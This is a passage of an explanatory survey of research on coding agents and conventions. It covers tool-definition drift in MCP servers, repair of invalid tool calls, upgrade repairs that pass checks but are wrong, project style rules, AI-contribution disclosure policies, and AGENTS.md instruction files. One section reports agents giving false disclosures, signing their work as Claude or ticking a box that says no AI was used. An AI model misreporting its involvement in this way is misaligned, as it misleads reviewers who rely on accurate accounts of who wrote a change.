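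Of the servers with several versions, 40.6% had at least one silent change, in which the content or destination changed but the identifiers stayed the same. This figure overstates the problem, because Kraishan counts every rewritten description as silent, even a corrected typo. More seriously, 370 servers (4.2%) kept their name but moved their remote address to a different host. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

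The registry doesn't store tool definitions, so the census can't show how often tools themselves change. If the payments team published its refund tool there and then changed `amount` from cents to dollars, the registry's records would stay the same.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. Kraishan suggests that careless development may cause both. However, only 56% of the scanner's findings in a hand-checked sample were real.

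Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions and that clients ask for consent again when a server moves to a new host. Until then, a client can record each server's host and packages and warn the user if either changes. It could also save the tool definitions it receives and warn the user if they have changed at the next connection. This would catch a renamed field or an edited description, but not a change the payments team made only in its own code.

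### How interface drift affects a model

Renaming a tool's parameter breaks ordinary programs that use the old name, but a model reads the current definition before each call, so it might use the new name. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) tested how well this works when a tool's names, parameters or description change while agents are still using it, which is called interface drift.

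Researchers gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 conversations that each required one tool call. They then changed the tools' definitions without changing what the tools did, and adjusted the reference answers to match. Finally, they let the model repair invalid calls.

| Change | Original accuracy | After the change | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated examples and promotional wording in the description | 76.0% | 74.7% | 81.3% |
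| Renamed and reordered parameters | 76.7% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| One similar tool added as a distractor | 75.7% | 71.0% | 81.7% |
| All of these together | 76.3% | 71.3% | 81.3% |

The model succeeded in two fewer conversations out of 300 with the new parameters, and four fewer with the outdated descriptions. Its score on the unchanged tools varied by three conversations between runs, so these drops could easily be noise. With the distractor, it succeeded in 14 fewer, but each conversation originally came with only one tool, so the distractor gave the model a choice it hadn't had before. An agent that already has 40 tools might be affected less by one more, or it might already be choosing badly.

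The repair method, SchemaShield-Lite, checks each call for a valid tool name, the required fields and the right structure. If the call fails any of these checks, the model gets a list of the errors, its original call and the tool's current definition, and tries once more. If the call named no tool, the model first has to choose one from those available.

In the main test on the same conversations, with all the changes applied, repair raised accuracy from 71.7% to 81.3%. It recovered 19 of the 22 conversations that the model had got right before the changes but wrong after them. On 200 tasks from another benchmark, with more severe changes, repair raised accuracy from 58.0% to 80.5% and recovered 33 of 45 such failures. It broke no call that had been correct. Asking the model to try again without the error list helped far less, with accuracy of 72.7% on the conversations and 61.0% on the other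 tasks in separate runs. Repair also fixes mistakes unrelated to the changes, so it can raise accuracy above its original level. It added about a third to the tokens used on the conversations and almost half on the other tasks.

A validator can't catch a call that is valid but wrong. After the changes, the model got 85 of the 300 conversations wrong, and in 22 of those its call passed validation. On the other benchmark, 11 of 84 wrong calls passed. The tests also covered only changes that preserved a tool's meaning. If `amount` had switched from cents to dollars, the refund call would still have passed validation, so the repair step would never have run.

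The results also varied between models. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2.5 percentage points on the second benchmark. Llama 4 Scout often failed to name a tool, and repair recovered just one of its 11 failures.

In further tests on three other models, 13 calls were still wrong after repair. Chattopadhyay and colleagues attributed 11 of them to overly strict scoring. For example, the scorer treated "regular_season" and "regular season" as different answers, and did the same with 2023-11-10 and 11-10. A person would accept either version, but an API that compares exact text might not, so some of these could be real failures in practice.

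### Repairs that run and give wrong results

An agent that maintains code also has to handle changes other people make to the software that code depends on. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that had to keep doing the same job after an upgrade of Python, Node.js (which runs JavaScript outside a browser) or the SQLite database. Some upgrades cause an error, for example by removing a function. Others change the result without an error, so a task's priority might print as "3" instead of "Priority.HIGH".

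The study has 73 tasks based on 60 documented changes. In its main part, a model repairs a program by choosing from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair and identify the wrong ones with hidden tests. They then measured how many wrong repairs would pass the kind of check a team might run before release.

The check passed 41.0% of the wrong repairs when it used only typical inputs. It passed 6.5% when the researchers added one edge input, which they wrote from the release note to test the documented change. Both checks blocked only 1.0% of the correct repairs.

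One of the tasks involves newer versions of Python, which by default refuse to convert a whole number of more than 4,300 digits to text. Testing whether a repair handles this limit requires a number that exceeds it, such as one with 4,500 digits. But a repair that raises the limit to 5,000 digits would pass that test and later fail on a number with 6,000. Chen and colleagues found wrong repairs of this kind, with a limit slightly off, among those that passed the edge input.

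Four models then made repairs themselves. The table shows how many wrong repairs each would have released in 456 attempts.

| Model | No check | Typical inputs | Typical inputs and the model's own tests | Typical inputs and the edge input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 9 | 7 |
| qwen3.6-35b-a3b | 97 | 49 | 30 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 47 | 8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 80 | 24 |

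The models read the inputs before making their repairs and could revise once after failing a check, so the edge input gave them information as well as testing their work. With it, gpt-oss-20b's correct repairs rose from 320 to 353. The effect was statistically significant for the three open models but not for GPT-5.6-luna, which made few mistakes even without it. The gains from the models' own tests weren't significant for any model.

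Release notes did not improve the first repair attempts of GPT-5.6-luna or Qwen3-8B. GPT-5.6-luna was correct on 37 of 45 Python tasks with or without them, while Qwen3-8B's score fell from 24 to 19 with them. The old program, the requirement and the sample inputs often contained enough information to work out the repair. The notes were more useful for testing, since they showed which inputs to try.

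A model can also write the edge input. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three inputs per task from the release note and the requirement, without seeing the program, and the share of wrong repairs that passed fell to 7.0%. When the researchers kept only the inputs for which the model judged that the old output was still required, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model had often misjudged the inputs that revealed the change.

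Models were also unreliable at predicting the right output. In a further experiment, they wrote whole programs and tests that stated the expected results. These tests rejected 61 of gpt-oss-20b's 94 correct programs because the stated results were wrong. It is safer to run the old program on the old version and record its output, as Chen and colleagues did for their added inputs. An agent should do this before the upgrade, while the old version is still easy to run.

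Whole programs from the strongest model were also harder to check. Among wrong programs that ran without error, the edge input cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b, but only from 71.3% to 48.1% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-luna result is based on only 23 wrong programs. The 41.0% figure depends on which wrong repairs were on the menu. With a larger menu it was 27.8%, and the edge input cut it to 4.5%.

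### Should tools be redesigned for agents?

Some developers advise replacing a command-line tool's usual options, such as `--region us-east-1`, with a single block of JSON, arguing that models handle structured data well. Microsoft's *Don’t rewrite your CLI for agents* (2026) tested this advice with an invented tool for deploying software. The task had more than 30 settings, some nested three levels deep. Five models each attempted it five times with ordinary options and five times with JSON.

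All 25 attempts with ordinary options succeeded, and 20 of 25 succeeded with JSON. The three strongest models succeeded every time with both, but JSON cost 4 to 11 times as much because they kept having to retry. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed three times with JSON because it couldn't get the quotation marks through PowerShell, the Windows command shell, intact, although it had written the right data.

Most of the extra cost seems to come from the shell. When Microsoft repeated the test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a Mac, which uses the Bash shell, JSON cost 1.5 times as much, compared with 9 times on Windows. These results aren't a reason to avoid JSON in MCP calls, because the client sends it to the server without a shell interpreting its quotation marks. A command that read its settings from a JSON file might also avoid much of the problem, but Microsoft didn't test one.

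The samples are small. If Haiku's three failures had been spread at random over its ten attempts, there would be about an 8% chance that all three involved JSON. Still, the test doesn't support removing options that work, and people's existing scripts may depend on them. Microsoft suggests keeping the options and adding JSON as an alternative if other programs need it.

Developers can often help agents more easily by improving a tool's description. Chattopadhyay and colleagues gave the model a short card for each tool with its name, purpose, required fields and types. On the altered tools from their second benchmark, first-attempt accuracy was 81.0% with the card and 64.0% without it. The card changes only what the model reads, so it can't break any program that already uses the tool.

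### Forming a convention and joining one

Language models can settle on a convention without anyone imposing it. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put between 24 and 200 copies of a model in a group and repeatedly paired them at random. Each agent in a pair chose a name from the same list, gained points if the two names matched and lost points if they didn't, then learned the other's choice. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group. The groups still came to agree on one name, and the result held for four different models.

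The groups often favoured particular names even when a single agent with no history showed no preference. The researchers also added agents that always chose a different name. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched. The number needed depended on the model and the name.

Calling the refund tool differs from playing the naming game, where any name would do, both sides could adapt, and each mismatch was obvious at once. The payments program already counts in cents and won't change to suit the agent. The tool also reports success when the amount is wrong, so the agent can't learn the convention by trial and error and has to find out what the payments team chose. The experiment doesn't test whether models are good at finding out an existing convention. A group of agents that all agreed to write amounts in dollars would still send the wrong refunds.

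Agents will meet both situations, sometimes in the same job. MCP hosts, for example, have no agreed name for the file that lists their servers. Majeed and colleagues found that 85.2% of hosts keep the list in a file, but the most common name, `mcp.json`, appeared in only 30.7% of those. A developer starting a new host can choose any name, and might reasonably pick the most common one, but an agent adding a server to an existing host has to use the name that host expects. If the host reads `mcp_servers.json` and the agent creates a new `mcp.json`, the host will probably ignore it, and the new tools won't appear.

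## Editing code in a project's own style

Departures from a project's coding style often cause no visible problem, unlike a misnamed settings file, which an agent soon notices because its new tools don't appear. If the functions in the billing program have names like `get_customer` and an agent adds one called `fetchInvoice`, the program runs just as well, but the code becomes harder to review, search or trace later.

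### What a consistent style is for

Keeping to the existing style makes a change easier to review. Suppose the billing agent fixes the rounding by changing two lines and also reformats the other 400 lines of the file. The reviewer then has to read 402 changed lines to find the two that matter. Goel and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers preferred small, focused changes and took longer to review large ones.

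Consistent names make searches reliable. A developer looking for the code that loads invoices will probably search for `get_invoice`, because the project's other names follow that pattern. If the function is instead named `fetchInvoice`, the search will miss it, and the developer may write a second function that does the same job. A later bug fix may then reach only one of them.

Reformatting also obscures the change history. Git's `blame` command shows which commit last changed each line. For an odd-looking rounding rule, that might be a commit titled "Round half up, as the tax office requires". Once an agent reindents the line, `blame` shows the agent's commit instead. Git can skip a commit that only reformats code, but if the commit also fixes a bug, skipping it hides the fix too.

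Almost any style would give a project these benefits if all its code followed it. But some rules that look like style serve a purpose beyond consistency. Django's guidelines tell contributors to test for a true value with `assertIs(x, True)` instead of `assertTrue(x)`, because `assertTrue(x)` accepts anything that Python treats as true, including the number 1 and the text "no", and so can hide a bug. Dang and colleagues show an agent's patch that broke this rule and still passed the whole test suite. The agent had used `assertTrue` on the result of Python's `all` function, which is always True or False, so breaking the rule did no harm in that case.

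### Cosmetic edits that change what a program does

Other programs can rely on a name or on the order of lines, so an edit that looks cosmetic can change behaviour.

Suppose a billing program exports invoices in several formats. When a customer asks for a CSV file, the program joins "export_" and "csv" and runs the function with that name. An agent notices that similar functions elsewhere begin with `write_`, so it renames `export_csv` to `write_csv`. It searches for other uses of `export_csv` and finds none, because the program builds the name as it runs. The next customer who asks for a CSV file gets an error. If the program falls back to PDF when it can't find a function, the customer gets a PDF instead, with no error.

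Reordering a Python file's imports can change what the program does, because Python runs a file's code the first time another file imports it. Suppose a script imports `regional_settings`, which sets the currency to euros, and then `invoices`, which reads the currency as it loads and uses dollars if none has been set. An agent that sorts the imports alphabetically puts `invoices` first, and a bill for €50 becomes a bill for $50. Sorting imports is normally harmless, and Django requires it. Where the order matters, a developer can add a comment that exempts the line from automatic sorting and warns the next reader.

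Astropy, an astronomy library, requires test files to be named `test_*.py` or `*_test.py`, the only names pytest looks for by default. If an agent renames `test_rounding.py` to `rounding_tests.py`, pytest skips the file. In a project with 240 tests, 12 of them in that file, pytest would then run only 228 and report that they all passed.

Before renaming anything, an agent should search the project, including settings and templates, for both the full name and parts of it. Afterwards, it should check that the number of tests hasn't fallen.

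### How well agents follow written rules

SWE-CC, a benchmark by Dang and colleagues, measures how well agents follow 823 project rules. Claude Opus 5 first extracted 1,759 rules from the projects' contributor documentation. The benchmark includes only those that were mandatory and concerned something a program could inspect, such as a changed file, a commit message or the record of commands the agent ran.

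The model then wrote a checker for each rule. For example, SymPy, a mathematics library, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters, so the checker for this rule counts the characters in the first line of each of the agent's commit messages. If the agent made no commit, the rule doesn't apply and the agent gets no credit for following it. Nearly all the checkers came with at least three test cases, covering work that follows the rule, work that breaks it and work to which it doesn't apply.

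The checkers don't use a language model to grade, so the same work always gets the same result. But 64% of them only approximate their rule. For example, Django's rule is that the first line of a commit message should be in the past tense, while most projects use the imperative. Django's checker accepts a leading verb if it ends in "-ed" or is on a list of 118 irregular forms. Its results matched a reader's on 99.6% of 3,661 commits. A cruder checker, for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, treats any new class with a `fit` method as a prediction model.

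Two engineers reviewed 150 of the checkers and accepted 87.2% on average, after weighting for project size. Most of the faulty checkers applied a rule too widely. Counting only the exact checkers would change the compliance rates by at most 4.7 percentage points.

The 500 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs. Agents had to fix each bug, commit the change and write a pull request. Four models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5) attempted every task in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. In each scaffold, they attempted it once with only the address of the project's rules and once with a local file listing all the rules, for a total of 8,000 runs. Each cell below gives the share of applicable rules that agents followed, first with the address and then with the file.

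| Kind of rule | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.0% → 85.1% | 84.2% → 85.9% |
| Tests | 67.4% → 71.4% | 71.0% → 74.6% |
| Documentation | 62.7% → 61.1% | 62.2% → 62.6% |
| Commits | 59.9% → 87.0% | 63.4% → 90.1% |
| Code quality checks | 41.1% → 56.1% | 41.5% → 54.4% |
| Pull requests and releases | 36.4% → 51.6% | 39.6% → 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 15.3% → 26.6% | 20.6% → 30.7% |
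| All rules | 55.7% → 64.4% | 58.2% → 67.0% |

(The table leaves out rules for specialised changes, which rarely applied.) The share of bugs fixed fell only slightly, from 81.7% to 81.4% with mini-SWE-agent and from 83.9% to 83.1% with OpenHands.

Compliance with commit rules rose the most, by about 27 points in each scaffold. These rules are among the most arbitrary (Django and Flask have opposite rules on issue numbers), but a model can easily follow one it has read. The file made little difference to compliance with language-style rules, probably because they match habits that models pick up from public code.

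Only 12 rules (1.5%) had a counterpart in another project, but this probably understates the overlap, because the comparison counted only rules that shared most of their words. It would miss rules that require the same thing in different words.

Poor compliance is only partly due to agents failing to find the rules. Agents given only the address of the rules seldom tried to fetch them. Agents given the file opened it in 91.6% of runs, but still broke about a third of the applicable rules. Kimi K2.5 in mini-SWE-agent opened the file in only 42.6% of runs, and its compliance rose by one point.

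The compliance rate can also be higher for an agent that does less. In one example, a one-line commit with no pull request text was subject to only 6 rules and followed them all, scoring 100%. A fuller contribution with a description and a release note followed 23 of 24, scoring 96%. Because every task was a bug fix, 304 of the 823 rules did not apply in any run, including most of those on specialised work such as retiring an old function.

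### Why disclosure is more than a convention

Part of the low score on AI-assisted contributions comes from rules that no unattended agent can satisfy. Eighteen of SWE-CC's checkers, most of them for AI rules, concern a person's part in the work, such as certifying that someone has read and understood the change. SWE-CC has only 37 AI rules, so these checkers could lower the score considerably.

Many projects have only recently written such rules. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified the AI policies of 281 popular or well-known projects and organisations. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. In a separate set of 92 files devoted to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026, and half of the files had already changed. A model's training data is therefore unlikely to include a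 project's current policy.

The form of an AI disclosure is a convention, since either an "Assisted-by" or a "Co-authored-by" line would work if everyone used it. Some projects want an "Assisted-by" line at the end of the commit message, while others forbid the "Co-authored-by" line that some agents add by default.

Disclosing AI use helps reviewers, who traditionally assume that a patch has a human author who understands it and can answer questions about it. If a model wrote the patch, they may want to check it more closely or ask who will take responsibility for it. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang and He, 2026) studied 67 prominent projects and found concerns about accountability, verification, the provenance of code and reviewers' limited time. These concerns don't depend on other projects' disclosure rules, so an agent that finds a disclosure rule but no set format should still disclose,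 for example by stating in the pull request which model it used and for what.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, tested whether agents follow repositories' rules for AI-assisted work. Their benchmark, RepoComplianceBench, has 106 simple issues from 49 repositories whose AI rules fall into four groups: refuse banned work, disclose AI use, run required checks, or hand a step to a human. Four agents fixed the issues and prepared pull requests, in some runs without help and in others with the relevant rule quoted in the repository's instruction file. If an agent broke the rule in an unaided run, it got one message that named the rule and asked for a correction.

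| Model | Disclosed unaided | Disclosed with the rule quoted | Disclosed after feedback | Withdrew banned work after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 20% | 81% | 4 of 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 60% | 55% | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 76% | 96% | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 77% | 97% | 7 of 30 |

When the rule wasn't in the instruction file, unaided agents opened the file containing it in only 12 of 347 runs. With feedback, they were much better at adding steps they had skipped. GPT-5.3-Codex ran at least one of the required checks in 4% of unaided runs and in every run with feedback. But no agent refused banned work unaided, and quoting the ban led to only three refusals, all by GPT-5.5.

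These refusal figures need some care because the researchers treated a finished commit and pull request description as a submission, although nothing left the test environment. A project's contribution rules don't necessarily stop a user from fixing a private copy. An agent could follow those rules and still help the user by making the fix locally, saying that the project doesn't accept AI contributions, and not writing a pull request. The samples are also small, with 25 to 30 valid runs for most results and only 9 or 10 per agent for rules on handing over to a human.

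Some disclosures followed the format but were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V4-Pro sometimes signed their work as Claude, and some agents ticked a box stating that no AI had been used. A checker that tested only whether a disclosure was present would accept the wrong name, even though it misinforms the reviewer. Yang and colleagues suggest having the scaffold fill in the model's name, which it already has.

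### Refactoring mixed into other work

An agent that restructures code while fixing something else can make its change hard to review, even if it follows every written rule. In *Agentic Refactoring* (2025), Horikawa, Li and colleagues examined 14,998 commits by coding agents in Java projects and found 51,412 refactorings, such as renamed variables and relocated classes. Of these, 36.6% were in commits whose messages didn't indicate any refactoring.

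The real share is probably higher, because the researchers searched commit messages for keywords that included forms of "fix", "add" and "change". A commit called "Fix rounding" that also renamed ten variables would count as openly refactoring. The results may not apply to other agents or languages, since OpenAI's Codex made 89.3% of the commits.

People mix refactoring into their fixes too. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 3,691 agent patches with the human solutions to the same 128 Java issues. It found refactoring in 21.4% of the agents' patches and 36.7% of the humans', although none of the issues was mainly about refactoring. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agent patches with refactoring were less likely to compile, after adjusting for differences such as task difficulty and patch size. Refactoring had no significant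 link with whether agent patches solved the issue.

The human patches had all been accepted as correct solutions, while many of the agents' patches failed, so the human patches are a better guide to what a reviewer would welcome. The averages also don't show the worst cases. Tian and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to remove three lines of unused code and produced 16,881 lines of changes in 89 files.

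Refactoring is riskier for agents in another way. It is one of the kinds of work in which Ferdous and colleagues flagged agents' patches for potential breaking changes more often than human ones.

### Code that works but doesn't fit

Formatters and functional tests are unlikely to detect when an agent breaks a convention about what a value means. In *Assessing internal quality while coding with an agent*, Doernenburg (2026) describes asking agents to add GitLab support to CCMenu, a Mac app that shows whether software builds have succeeded. The app already supported GitHub, a similar service.

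Requests to either service can include an access token, but public information doesn't require one. CCMenu's code marks the token as optional, using a Swift feature that distinguishes "no value" from any string. The agent's new GitLab functions required a token, so a later step that had no token wouldn't compile. When Doernenburg pasted in the error, the agent made the calling code send an empty string whenever the token was missing.

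The code now compiled and mostly worked, but the project had two ways to represent a missing token. A developer who later wrote a check for a missing value would overlook the empty string. Every call to one of these functions also needed the same fix. The right repair was to make the token optional by adding a question mark to each function's declaration.

The agents also wrote their own code to build web addresses in several places instead of calling the project's existing functions. Some of this code left out an option to use a different address for testing. A reviewer who checked only that the feature worked would have missed this.

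Doernenburg calls his account an anecdote. The token error came from an earlier attempt with Claude Sonnet 3.5, and he found that Sonnet 4.5 wrote better code, though still not of high quality. Before an agent writes a parallel version of a feature, it should read how the existing version represents missing values, errors and settings.

### How large should a change be?

Line counts are a poor measure of whether an agent has changed too much. In the SWE-bench Verified runs that Goel and colleagues studied, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the human developer. But 61% of the agents' extra edits were to tests and 13% were to documentation, which a project's rules may require. The tests the agents added caught 68.1% of the small bugs the researchers planted in the patched code, while the existing regression tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

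Unrequested changes to the program itself are harder to justify, because each one carries a small risk. Suppose each rename independently has a 1% chance of breaking something that no test covers. The chance that 40 renames break at least one thing is then 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The person who asked for a rounding fix takes on that risk without having asked for the renames.

A reasonable rule is to keep an edit only if the task needs it or a project rule requires it for that task. In the billing program, that covers the two-line fix, a test for it and a changelog entry if the project keeps a changelog. The agent should write new lines in the project's style and leave old lines as they are. If a clean fix requires restructuring, the agent should put the restructuring in a separate commit or pull request so that a reviewer can check that it doesn't change behaviour. It can mention other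 improvements it noticed without making them.

Agents can partly check their own work against this rule. Goel and colleagues asked models to justify every block in their finished patches and remove any they couldn't justify. About two-thirds of the code the models removed was unneeded, but they found only 35.5% of all the unneeded code. Removing the blocks broke 1.8% of the patches.

The researchers also tried reverting each block and leaving it out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. This removed 67.3% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the code it removed was needed, and 10.9% of the patches stopped working. An agent can use this method to find blocks to review, but it shouldn't delete them just because the tests pass.

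### If agents do most of the reading

Local style could arguably matter less as agents do more of the reading. An agent can process a 400-line diff without tiring, and it reads tabs as easily as spaces. If no person ever opened a file, its layout might hardly matter, and a formatter could restore any layout when needed.

This argument is stronger for layout than for names. Coding agents often find code by searching for text, so an agent that searches for `get_invoice` will miss `fetchInvoice`, just as a developer would. No matter who reads the code, the rename would still break the program that builds the name `export_csv` at runtime, and pytest would still skip the misnamed test file.

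People also remain responsible for what agents write. Of the AI policies that Hora and colleagues examined, 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, understanding or testing the change, and 43.4% hold the human contributor accountable. Contributors will find it hard to vouch for a two-line fix if the agent has also reformatted hundreds of other lines.

Doernenburg argues from experience, rather than measurement, that agents, like humans, find complicated code harder to work with. But simple code can still be inconsistent in style, so the objection may be right about indentation and spacing. Even so, an agent gains little by departing from a project's layout, because matching the surrounding lines takes almost no effort and the maintainers can drop the rule for the whole project if they no longer need it.

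## Writing conventions into instruction files

Many teams put a project's important rules in an instruction file, which tells coding agents how to work in the repository, because agents seldom look for the rules themselves. The best-known files are AGENTS.md, an open format that many tools read, and CLAUDE.md, used by Anthropic's Claude Code. A census cited in *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found agent instructions in 26.3% of 22,854 popular GitHub repositories.

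*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) explains that the tool adds the instruction file's text to the model's prompt at the start of a session and keeps it there while the agent works. The agent therefore doesn't have to decide to open the file.

### What the files contain and how they combine

An instruction file is ordinary Markdown. AGENTS.md has no required sections or fixed schema (Kearns, 2026, *Writing an effective AGENTS.md*), so the files vary a great deal. Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 instruction files from 1,925 repositories for *Agent READMEs*. One had 21 lines, while another had 329 lines in 74 sections. The median length was 336 words for OpenAI's Codex, 485 for Claude Code and 535 for GitHub Copilot.

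Most files covered test procedures (75.9%), implementation details (70.8%) and architecture (68.1%), but fewer than 15% mentioned security or performance. Developers revised the files often, mostly with small additions, and seldom deleted anything. Many agents can write a first version, usually through the `/init` command.

A large repository can have a separate AGENTS.md file for each subproject. According to the format's own site, agents read the nearest file in the directory tree, and that file takes precedence. A user's explicit request overrides everything, according to the site's FAQ, which Augment Code quotes.

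Tools apply this rule in different ways. Suppose the billing repository's main file tells agents to write dates year first, and a second file in the `exports` folder tells them to keep invoice dates day first. A tool that reads only the closest file would give the model the second rule but none of the main file's other instructions. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, merges the files from the top folder down to the one the user is working in, with the deeper files later in the prompt. The model then sees both date rules and has to work out which applies. If the user starts in the top folder, the `exports` file isn't on that path. Adding "This replaces the main file's rule on dates" to the second file can remove one source of confusion.

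Codex also reads a personal instruction file from the user's home folder, and a file called `AGENTS.override.md` replaces the ordinary `AGENTS.md` in the same folder (*AGENTS.md Advanced Patterns*, 2026). Two developers can therefore run the same agent in the same repository under different rules. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* lists a forgotten override as one cause of wrong guidance.

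### How often agents follow the files

*Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) compared 6,541 real commits by Copilot, Claude Code and Codex with the instructions in force when the agents made them. The study covered 268 repositories and 621 versions of their instruction files.

A language model extracted 14,902 possible instructions and classified 6,552 of them as explicit instructions for concrete actions that leave evidence in the project. This excluded instructions such as "run the linter", because a finished commit doesn't show whether the agent ran it. For each of the 6,552, a second model wrote ten checking scripts and ten pairs of invented commits, with one commit in each pair following the instruction and the other breaking it. The researchers accepted a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another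 script. This produced scripts for 4,123 instructions, of which 2,053 had at least one relevant commit to check.

On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits. But they always followed 54.4% of the instructions, never followed 37.3%, and followed the other 8.3% only some of the time. If this is right, a team can learn little about the other rules by checking a few at random.

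The two peaks need some care, because the evidence for each instruction is thin. The median instruction had three relevant commits, and 26.3% had only one, which can give no score except 0% or 100%. To see how much this matters, suppose agents followed every instruction 60% of the time, independently at each commit. With three commits, the chance of a perfect score or a zero would be

0.6³ + 0.4³ = 0.28

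and with five commits it would be about 9%. Yet among instructions with at least five commits, 86.2% were still at one extreme. Small numbers exaggerate the peaks, but they can't explain them.

Faulty scripts might explain more. Only 67 (71.3%) of the 94 accepted scripts that one of the researchers checked by hand did what the instruction said. The most common fault was treating an example as a requirement. For instance, a script for "name test files like `test_invoice.py`" might require that exact name. It would then fail nearly every commit, however many there were, and the instruction would appear in the "never" group.

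Other scripts were too lenient. Of the accepted scripts, 62.3% passed a commit that touched no relevant files. The researchers therefore checked only commits with the right type of file, but a commit can contain a Python file that has nothing to do with a particular Python rule. The scripts also read whole files instead of only the changed lines, so an old violation could count against an agent each time it edited the file. Errors like these tend to repeat across commits, so collecting more commits wouldn't remove them. Some errors raise the scores and others lower them, and Voria and colleagues couldn't estimate the net effect.

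The figures also don't show how much the files changed agents' behavior. An agent might write Python names in lower case without being told to, and the researchers had no matching commits made without a file to compare against.

Agents followed instructions about implementation details more often than those about testing (63.6% vs. 49.2%). This was the only difference between instruction types that remained statistically significant when the researchers excluded instructions with few commits. Copilot averaged 66.0%, compared with 52.2% for Claude Code and 51.2% for Codex. The comparison doesn't adjust for differences in the agents' instructions, so Copilot may have had easier ones.

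### Better compliance without more solved tasks

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on what instruction files add. Its benchmark has 138 tasks from 12 Python repositories whose developers had written such files. Four agents attempted each task once without a file, once with a file generated by the agent's own tool, and once with the developers' file. Tests determined whether each attempt solved the task.

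| Model | No file | Generated file | Developers' file | Cost per task, without and with the developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 → $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 → $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 → $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 → $0.15 |

The developers' files raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.21). Generated files lowered it by about 2 points, which could also be chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, generated files made almost no difference to the success rate. They raised costs by 20% on those tasks and 23% on the new ones, while the developers' files raised costs by about 19%.

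The agents hadn't ignored the files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and searched and read more code. This extra work probably explains the higher cost better than file length, which had no clear relationship with cost.

Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions well, which seems to conflict with the 37.3% of instructions that agents never followed in real commits. Both results could be right, because using a named tool is much easier than applying a naming rule to every new function.

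An agent can follow conventions better without solving more tasks, because functional tests rarely check conventions. In the Jinja example, the new option worked whether or not the agent wrote a changelog entry. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks, and a rule in the instruction file raises the share of its patches with a changelog entry from 20% to 90%. If entries are equally common in working and failing patches, the number of working patches with an entry rises from 12 to 54, while the number that pass the tests stays at 60.

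Much of what generated files contain is also available elsewhere. Nearly all the files generated by three of the four models included an overview of the repository, but agents with a file were no quicker to reach the code that needed changing. When the researchers deleted the repositories' other documentation, generated files raised the success rate by 2.7% on average.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, examined why the files don't help agents pass more tests. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 attempted 15 tasks and Codex with GPT-5.5 attempted 17, all from three Python repositories. They made three attempts at each task under each of three conditions, for a total of 288 valid runs:

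| Guidance | Claude Code passed | Codex passed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole AGENTS.md in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Wiki pages to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Khatri then looked at runs that had failed only a few tests. In one, the task called for refreshing a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that waited for a failure and then retried. In another, the agent found the right rule in the code but connected its check incorrectly. A general guide to the project wouldn't have supplied the missing skill.

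The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. Khatri estimates that it had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point improvement, and that reliably detecting a 10-point one would take 120 to 200 tasks.

The guide for opshin, a compiler, may have saved Claude Code time, as it includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the whole suite 3.67 times per attempt without the guide and 2.44 times with it, and its average time fell by 23%. This involved only a few tasks, Khatri noticed the pattern afterwards, and Codex showed no such saving. But it suggests why studies disagree about cost, since a file that discourages slow tests could save money, while one that asks for more tests will probably cost more. Earlier research by Lulla and colleagues, which Voria and colleagues cite, linked AGENTS.md files to a 28.6% shorter running time. Khatri suggests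 that the studies disagree because they used different families of agent, but describes Gloaguen and colleagues' agents as Claude models, when only one of the four was.

### Rewriting "use proper dates"

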